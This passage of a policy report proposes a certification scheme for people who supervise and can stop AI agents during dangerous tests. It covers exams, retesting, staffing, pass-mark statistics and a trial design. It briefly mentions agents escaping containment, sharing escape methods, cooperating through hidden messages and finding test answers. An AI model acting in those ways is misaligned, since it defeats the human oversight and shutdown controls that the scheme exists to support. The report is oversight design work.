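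The number of planted faults matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a competent supervisor handles 90% of them and an incompetent one handles half, with each fault independent of the others.

| Rule for passing | Competent candidates who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Handle all of 4 faults | 66% | 6% |
| Handle at least 3 of 4 | 95% | 31% |
| Handle at least 6 of 8 | 96% | 14% |

Candidates sit two sessions because eight faults separate the two groups better than four do, and slightly better than the strict examiner in the earlier invented example. Candidates should also fail if they repeatedly stop harmless runs, or if they let an unmistakable breach continue. These extra conditions would lower both groups' pass rates a little.

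### Supervised work

After the exams, candidates work 15 shifts under a certified supervisor, in which they must check at least five environments, give and receive three handovers, and stop a run in two unannounced drills. The scheme specifies these tasks because somebody could spend hundreds of quiet hours at a screen without ever stopping an agent, although an hours requirement would be simpler to count.

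The mentor signs off on each task and should not be the candidate's manager, because a manager who is short of staff may approve candidates too early. Mentors who sign off on work they did not see risk losing their own certification.

### When to retest

Supervisors repeat the simulated shift every two years, and sooner if the model or its tools change significantly. The early repeat is needed because a supervisor who passed in April 2026 could have been facing agents by July that shared escape methods, though a fixed date is simpler to administer.

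| Change | What supervisors do |
|---|---|
| A monitoring screen looks different | Read a notice |
| The company replaces its monitor or stop tool | Pass a short practical test before the next shift |
| A model shows a new ability that affects containment, such as cooperating through hidden messages | Pass a new four-hour simulation before supervising that model |
| An incident reveals a fault that the course left out | Read a notice within a week and face the fault in the next drill |

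The levels follow the same principle as differences training for pilots. A product release is a poor trigger, because developers also test models they never mean to release. The developer should list every change, including those it considers minor, and the certification body should choose the level. Otherwise the developer could avoid a retest by calling a change trivial.

Small changes also add up. OpenAI reports that security gaps often come from a combination of apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so the certification body should review the whole list every three months. Even four extra simulations a year would take each supervisor two days, or about 1% of working time. Delay is the bigger problem, because a developer could not run dangerous tests on the new model until enough supervisors had passed.

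### Suspension, appeal and changing jobs

The certification body can suspend a supervisor immediately for falsifying a record or deliberately starting a run without the required checks. It then has 14 days to hear the supervisor's side and confirm or lift the suspension. It cannot suspend a supervisor for an honest mistake that the supervisor reports within a day, although the mistake may lead to retraining.

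Employers could suspend supervisors faster, but they might use suspension against a supervisor who had stopped an expensive run. They can still withdraw a site endorsement, but if they do so within 90 days of the supervisor stopping a run, they must give the certification body a written reason, which the supervisor can challenge.

A candidate who fails can appeal to a panel of people who had no part in the decision. Examiners record every simulated shift, so the panel can watch the recording instead of relying on the original examiner's notes. In such a small field, panel members may know the candidate or work for a competitor, so the certification body could recruit one member from abroad and another from a related job, such as running the control room of a power grid.

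The core certification belongs to the supervisor and stays valid when they change employers. The site endorsement ends, and the new employer has to test the supervisor on its own system. An online register shows both credentials. Portability matters in this industry because employees often move between AI companies, as Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports.

### Who should do what

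| Function | Who does it | Alternative, and its main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Certification body, with the regulator's approval | Developers: the standard would describe what they already do |
| Supplying system knowledge | Developer, with a duty to disclose known failures | Outside experts: they learn of failures late |
| Training | Developer, or an outside course with accreditation | Certification body: it would examine its own students |
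| Core exam | Accredited certification body | Regulator: it would have to hire scarce experts |
| Site endorsement | Employer, with an auditor checking | Certification body: it cannot know every company's system |
| Observing exams | Regulator, sometimes without notice | Approval on paper: nobody sees how strictly examiners mark |

This arrangement depends on a duty to disclose. A developer should tell the certification body within seven days of learning that an agent escaped or tried to, that a monitor missed it, or that a stop tool failed. Without this duty, trainers and examiners would have to wait for public reports. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face attack three months after one of its teams first saw the message board.

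Only a regulator can enforce the duty, because a certification body cannot fine a developer. Australia's planned regulator could enforce it. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical expertise, but the government has not yet published draft legislation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification, enforceable containment and a power to stop as gaps in regulation. Tam's *United States* reports that several bipartisan American proposals on audits and shutdown have yet to become law.

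Outside courses also need checking. The Nautical Institute's *Certification and Accreditation Standard Vol.2* (2023), which covers training centres for operators of ships' positioning systems, offers a usable model. Two auditors normally visit while a course is running, one to examine the equipment and teaching and the other to examine the administration. Accreditation lasts three years, but the institute can visit without notice and audits a centre again if the centre changes its simulator. A new centre can get provisional approval to run up to two courses before its audit. An AI scheme should also require a new audit when a centre changes its simulated agents.

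### Would an audited employer programme be enough?

Developers could examine their own supervisors and have an independent auditor check the exams, much as the NRC's Part 53 lets companies examine operators at some reactors. Developers could start sooner and would have to share fewer secrets, and no certification body would have to depend on fees from a few dozen people.

Six American technology companies promised some of the necessary parts in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, they agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. A developer could add supervisors' exams to the controls its auditor examines. But the accord is voluntary and does not name the auditors or specify what they must test.

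The main weakness of employer-run certification is that a developer has a reason to pass its own staff when tests are waiting to be run. A contractor that works for several developers might also have to put the same engineer through several exams, none of which would count at another developer. An outside core exam with employer-run site endorsements is therefore the better design if there are enough candidates to support it. The case for a separate certification body would be much weaker if outside examiners retested a sample of employer-qualified supervisors and found that they met the same standard.

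### Before a certifier exists, and if it closes

The requirement should not take effect until an accredited body has examined enough people to fill the posts. If regulators set a date without knowing whether certifiers will be ready, they may have to postpone it repeatedly, as OSHA did with its certification requirement for crane operators.

Until then, people can work on a provisional credential. It lasts 12 months, names one employer and cannot be renewed. Before each dangerous run, a second person repeats the provisional supervisor's check of the environment. Governments sometimes give permanent status to everyone already in a job when a new rule begins. Doing so here would avoid disruption, but it would certify untested people.

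If the only certification body closes or loses accreditation, the regulator extends existing certifications for up to a year unless it has reason to doubt the exams. The body must deposit its records and question bank with the regulator in advance. Meanwhile, newcomers can qualify through an audited employer programme. OSHA's fallback for cranes, which accepts certification on the most similar machine, would work badly here because a new model may be dangerous in the ways it differs from the old one.

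### Protecting secrets

Examiners need to know how agents escaped, but they rarely need the model or the developer's code. The certification body can build its mock environment from common software and rewrite each real failure so it doesn't identify the company. The body can remove a detail that a developer objects to if the fault still tests the same skill, and the regulator settles disputes.

The Nautical Institute requires its auditors to keep what they learn confidential, not to copy training materials without permission, and to return them afterwards. Examiners of AI operators should accept similar terms, plus a one-year ban on working for a competing developer. The ban would make recruitment harder, so the certification body would have to compensate examiners for it.

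Exam questions also have to stay off any network that agents can reach, given what OpenAI's agents did to find test answers.

### Background vetting

In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record conversations using a device hidden behind a conference-room television. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, according to Mint. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information.

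Certifying a supervisor's competence should be separate from security vetting, with different decision-makers, records and appeals, because a spy could pass the exam and an honest employee could pass the background check without knowing how to stop an AI agent. The employer or a government agency should do the vetting, and the certification body should never see the file. The register should not show that a supervisor was refused clearance, because another company might mistake the refusal for a failed exam.

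Test supervisors will often need vetting. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that running a cyber or biological test could expose a person to export-controlled information. It calls for a published, risk-based framework and notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum allows federal agencies to help AI companies vet staff.

Access rules can change quickly, as the same article shows. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. If certification had depended on nationality, competent supervisors could have lost their credentials and regained them within three weeks. Had certification and access been decided separately, they would have lost only their access to those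 models.

### Staffing the post

Staffing a post at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave and training take 15% of their time, each person covers 34 hours and the post needs about five people. When one resigns, the other four cover 136 hours, which leaves four eight-hour shifts a week empty. A company that tests around the clock therefore needs a sixth person in training, or has to stop some tests while it recruits.

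For dangerous tests, a supervisor should be on duty, though not necessarily in the same building. Keeping supervisors on call at home would require fewer people, but a supervisor would have to wake up, log in and understand the situation while the agents kept working.

The requirement should apply only while such a test is running. By the same arithmetic, a university group that tests for 40 hours a week and can pause its agents overnight needs 1.2 people, so two in practice. If no supervisor logs in at the start of a shift, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond quickly.

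### Setting a pass mark for twenty people

If eight organisations each had two round-the-clock posts, they would need about 80 supervisors. If a quarter of them left each year, the certification body would examine 20 newcomers a year, plus fewer than 40 people due for their two-yearly retest. Many statistical methods for running fair exams assume far more candidates.

It helps to test candidates in groups. *Small Scale Credentialing Programs* (Foley, Terry and Wilkins, 2015) describes an optometry exam that needs new questions for every sitting because security is a priority and candidates get detailed feedback. Its organisers hold the exam on fixed dates, delay the results and include a large block of questions for comparing versions. Two sittings a year would suit test supervisors, who can work on provisional credentials while they wait.

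The pass mark should be based on a judgement about competence. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns that ranking candidates against one another can pass incompetent people and fail competent ones. If the bottom fifth always failed, four of the 20 newcomers would fail even in a year when all of them did well.

The Angoff method avoids this. As *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains, each judge can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would answer a question correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark. If judges think 90% of borderline candidates would get one question right, 60% a second and 45% a third, those three questions add 1.95 to it. Over 60 questions, the pass mark might be 41.

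Judges setting the pass mark may picture very different borderline candidates, and *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* points out that finding enough qualified judges can be difficult. Most of the obvious experts for this exam work with the candidates, so the certification body should recruit some judges from government testing institutes and computer security. It should let the judges try the questions before rating them.

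The next sitting of the exam needs different questions, which may be harder. The body could ask the judges to set a new pass mark each time. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* describes it as more logical to set the standard once and link later versions to it statistically (equating). But organisers may return to judges, the paper notes, when they do not trust statistics from a small number of candidates.

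Dwyer (2016), in *Maintaining Equivalent Cut Scores for Small Sample Test Forms*, tested this choice by drawing samples of 10, 25, 50 and 100 from the 4,397 candidates in a large national certification exam. Equating through shared questions consistently gave pass marks with less bias and less random error than asking judges to set them again. This is encouraging for an exam with 20 or 30 candidates, although questions about AI agents may go out of date faster than those in Dwyer's data.

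Assuming that every exam version is equally hard would be worse. Kim, von Davier and Haberman (in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022*, 2026) studied licensing exams with samples of 19 to 70 people and found that leaving scores unadjusted produced substantial bias, because the versions differed markedly in difficulty.

*Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method* (Livingston and Kim, 2008) proposes matching scores on two versions of an exam with a curve through two fixed end points and one middle point estimated from the data. Suppose both versions of the supervisor exam have 60 questions, 24 of them shared. The organisers fix the ends at 15 and 60 marks, so those scores mean the same on both versions. The new candidates average 38. Their answers to the shared questions suggest that they would have averaged 40 on the old version, so the new one is about two marks harder in the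 middle. The curve then matches the old pass mark of 41 to a new one of about 39.

Researchers disagree about which method is best. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* found that two other approaches worked best with 100 candidates or fewer. The certification body should choose its method before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the one that passes a favoured candidate. It should also replace the shared questions gradually, since 80 people who know one another can easily pass them on.

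The simulated shift needs its own pass mark. In medicine, examiners often score each candidate on a checklist and also give an overall verdict, then set the pass mark at the checklist score that corresponds to a "borderline" verdict. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* reports that this requires large numbers of candidates, so smaller South African groups use a version of the Angoff method instead. The choice of method can affect who passes. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* found that Angoff gave lower pass marks than the borderline methods for junior doctors, but found no significant difference for senior doctors.

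To set the pass mark for supervisors, judges should estimate how many of the eight faults a borderline candidate would handle, then compare that estimate with examiners' overall verdicts as these accumulate. If a pass mark of six appears too low in light of the verdicts, the body should raise it for future candidates only. To check whether examiners are becoming stricter or more lenient, it can add recordings from earlier years to their marking without telling them.

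### How to test the scheme

Escapes are too rare to show within a few years whether certification works, so a trial should rely on unannounced drills. Of the 80 supervisors, 40 chosen at random would take the course and exams in the first year and the rest in the second. While the second group waits, both groups would work on provisional credentials and face the same kinds of planted fault, four times each. The people scoring the drills would not know who had been certified.

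| What to measure | Result that would count against the scheme |
|---|---|
| Planted faults that supervisors handle | Little or no difference between the groups |
| Environments in which an outside tester finds a way to the internet | As many among certified supervisors |
| Harmless runs that supervisors stop | A large increase without better containment |
| Mistakes that supervisors report themselves | A fall, which could mean that people are hiding them |
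| Empty posts, delayed tests and small groups that give up testing | Losses out of proportion to the gain in safety |
| Exam scores compared with later drills | People who barely pass do as well as those who pass easily |

Suppose uncertified supervisors handle 60% of the faults and certified ones 75%. With 160 drills in each group, the trial would estimate the gain at 15 percentage points, give or take about 10. It could not reliably detect a gain of only a few points. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger still, because researchers learn less from four drills with one person than from four drills with different people, and certified supervisors may teach their colleagues what they learned.

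The government should end the scheme if the estimated gain is below five points. By the same arithmetic, a scheme with a true gain of 15 points would fail this test by chance about 3% of the time, and a useless one would pass just under 20% of the time. A second year of drills, held after the other supervisors had qualified, would help catch a useless scheme that passed the first.

The trial should also include drills in a sealed mock environment where only the automatic monitoring and shutdown system responds. If that system brings as many of the planted faults under control as certified supervisors do, and stops no more harmless runs, the regulator should drop the certification and focus on testing the automatic system.
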